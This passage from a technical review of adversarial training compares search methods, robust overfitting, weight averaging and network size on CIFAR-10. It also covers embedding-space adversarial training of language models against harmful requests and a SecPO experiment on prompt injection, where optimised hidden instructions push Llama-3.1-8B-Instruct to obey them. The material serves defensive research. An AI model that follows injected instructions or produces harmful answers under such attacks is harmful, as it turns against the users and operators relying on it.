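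Their method, BETA, instead maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class. It runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. Training still minimises cross-entropy at that perturbation, so the attacker and defender have different objectives. The table compares BETA with signed PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and "last" is the one at the end of training.

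| Training search | Clean accuracy, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

With ten steps, the new objective does not improve robustness at the best checkpoint. It does better at the end of training, when the network trained with signed PGD has lost some of its robustness. This gradual decline, called robust overfitting, typically begins after the first cut in the learning rate. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from the sudden collapse of single-step training.

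Cevher and co-authors attribute robust overfitting to using cross-entropy in the search. BETA avoids most of this overfitting, but their experiment changes the amount of search as well as the objective. Each BETA step computes nine gradients on CIFAR-10, one per wrong class, so the 20-step version computes 18 times as many gradients as ten-step signed PGD. The size of the decline from overfitting is also uncertain. It is more than six points under 40-step PGD but less than two under Auto-PGD, which is normally the stronger attack.

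### Perturbations reused across batches

Several methods save computation by carrying information from one search to the next. Free-AT trains on each batch several times in a row and reuses the gradients, so it doesn't need a separate search for every weight update. FGSM-PGI starts each search from information gathered earlier in training. In Pan and Yao's comparison, Free-AT took 33 minutes and reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM-PGI took 44 minutes and reached 49.9%.

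*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to study how a network works. It splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 simple components, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. For each piece of text, a second network assigns every component an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. If the decomposition is right, reducing the unimportant components in any combination should leave the model's output almost unchanged.

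An adversary tests this by multiplying each component by a number between $g$ and 1, chosen to change the output as much as possible. The allowed choices form a box, as they do for an image with an $\ell_\infty$ bound. The adversary uses Adam, an optimiser that scales the step in each coordinate using past gradients. It takes only three steps per training batch, but continues from where it stopped on the previous batch.

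This takes little compute, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the adversary might get stuck at a poor local maximum during training, which would make the adversarial loss useless. To evaluate the decomposition, they therefore start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps. They measure the change in the output with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are identical.

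| Steps in the fresh search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The decomposition withstands a 20-step attack reasonably well and fails completely against a 160-step one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness would be undesirable. Many inactive parts of a network each add a little noise, and a finely tuned adversary could keep only the noise that pushes the output in one direction. To discourage this, the test makes the adversary use the same choices for every text in a batch. Even so, whether the decomposition passes depends on how many steps the test allows, and there is no agreed number.

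### Adversarial training of language models

An image search can follow the gradient because pixel values are nearly continuous. Text consists of discrete tokens, and searching for harmful token sequences during training is expensive. Continuous adversarial training avoids this by perturbing the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the inner problem as

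$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p_\theta\big(y \mid E(x)+\delta\big) \quad\text{subject to } \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i,$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful answer and $E(x)$ the embeddings of the request. PGD usually performs the search, with a separate $\ell_2$ projection for each token.

This inner problem is easier to search than text, but most points near an embedding correspond to no token, and replacing a word can move its embedding further than the budget allows. Even an exact solution would not guarantee safety against rewritten prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method, MixAT, which combines the continuous search with some attacks on actual tokens and has a similar running time. It also describes latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal states instead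 of its input embeddings.

*SecPO* (2026) reports an experiment on search length for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. The search changed ten extra embeddings to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to follow the injected instruction. These embeddings started as those of common words such as "the" and "and". Training then used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

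The experiment compared five and ten search steps at three different positions for the extra embeddings. Ten steps gave a lower attack success rate at every position. The search started from scratch on every example and used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the result is evidence for longer searches in general more than for PGD.

### Separating the search from other causes

Weight averaging can have a large effect without changing the search. In Pan and Yao's experiments on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of PGD-trained networks under AutoAttack by 6.2 points. By comparison, going from 4 search steps to 16 in the 2020 experiment added 3.9 points. Pan and Yao took both PGD networks from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so stopping before robust overfitting does not alone explain the 6.2-point gain.

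Network size also affects robust accuracy. In 2023 a different group led by Wang published two robust CIFAR-10 networks, which Cevher and co-authors tested with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 67.3% for the WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the standard width, and 70.7% for the WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and sixteen times the standard width.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the larger of these networks as fifth for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. A WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, so the top score in that ranking was above 70.7%. That is at least 20 points higher than the best ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's comparison, but the search may not account for most of the difference. The leading networks are much larger, and Pan and Yao note that they increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images.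 They also warn that this much generated data can blur the boundary between training and test images and make robust accuracy look higher than it is.
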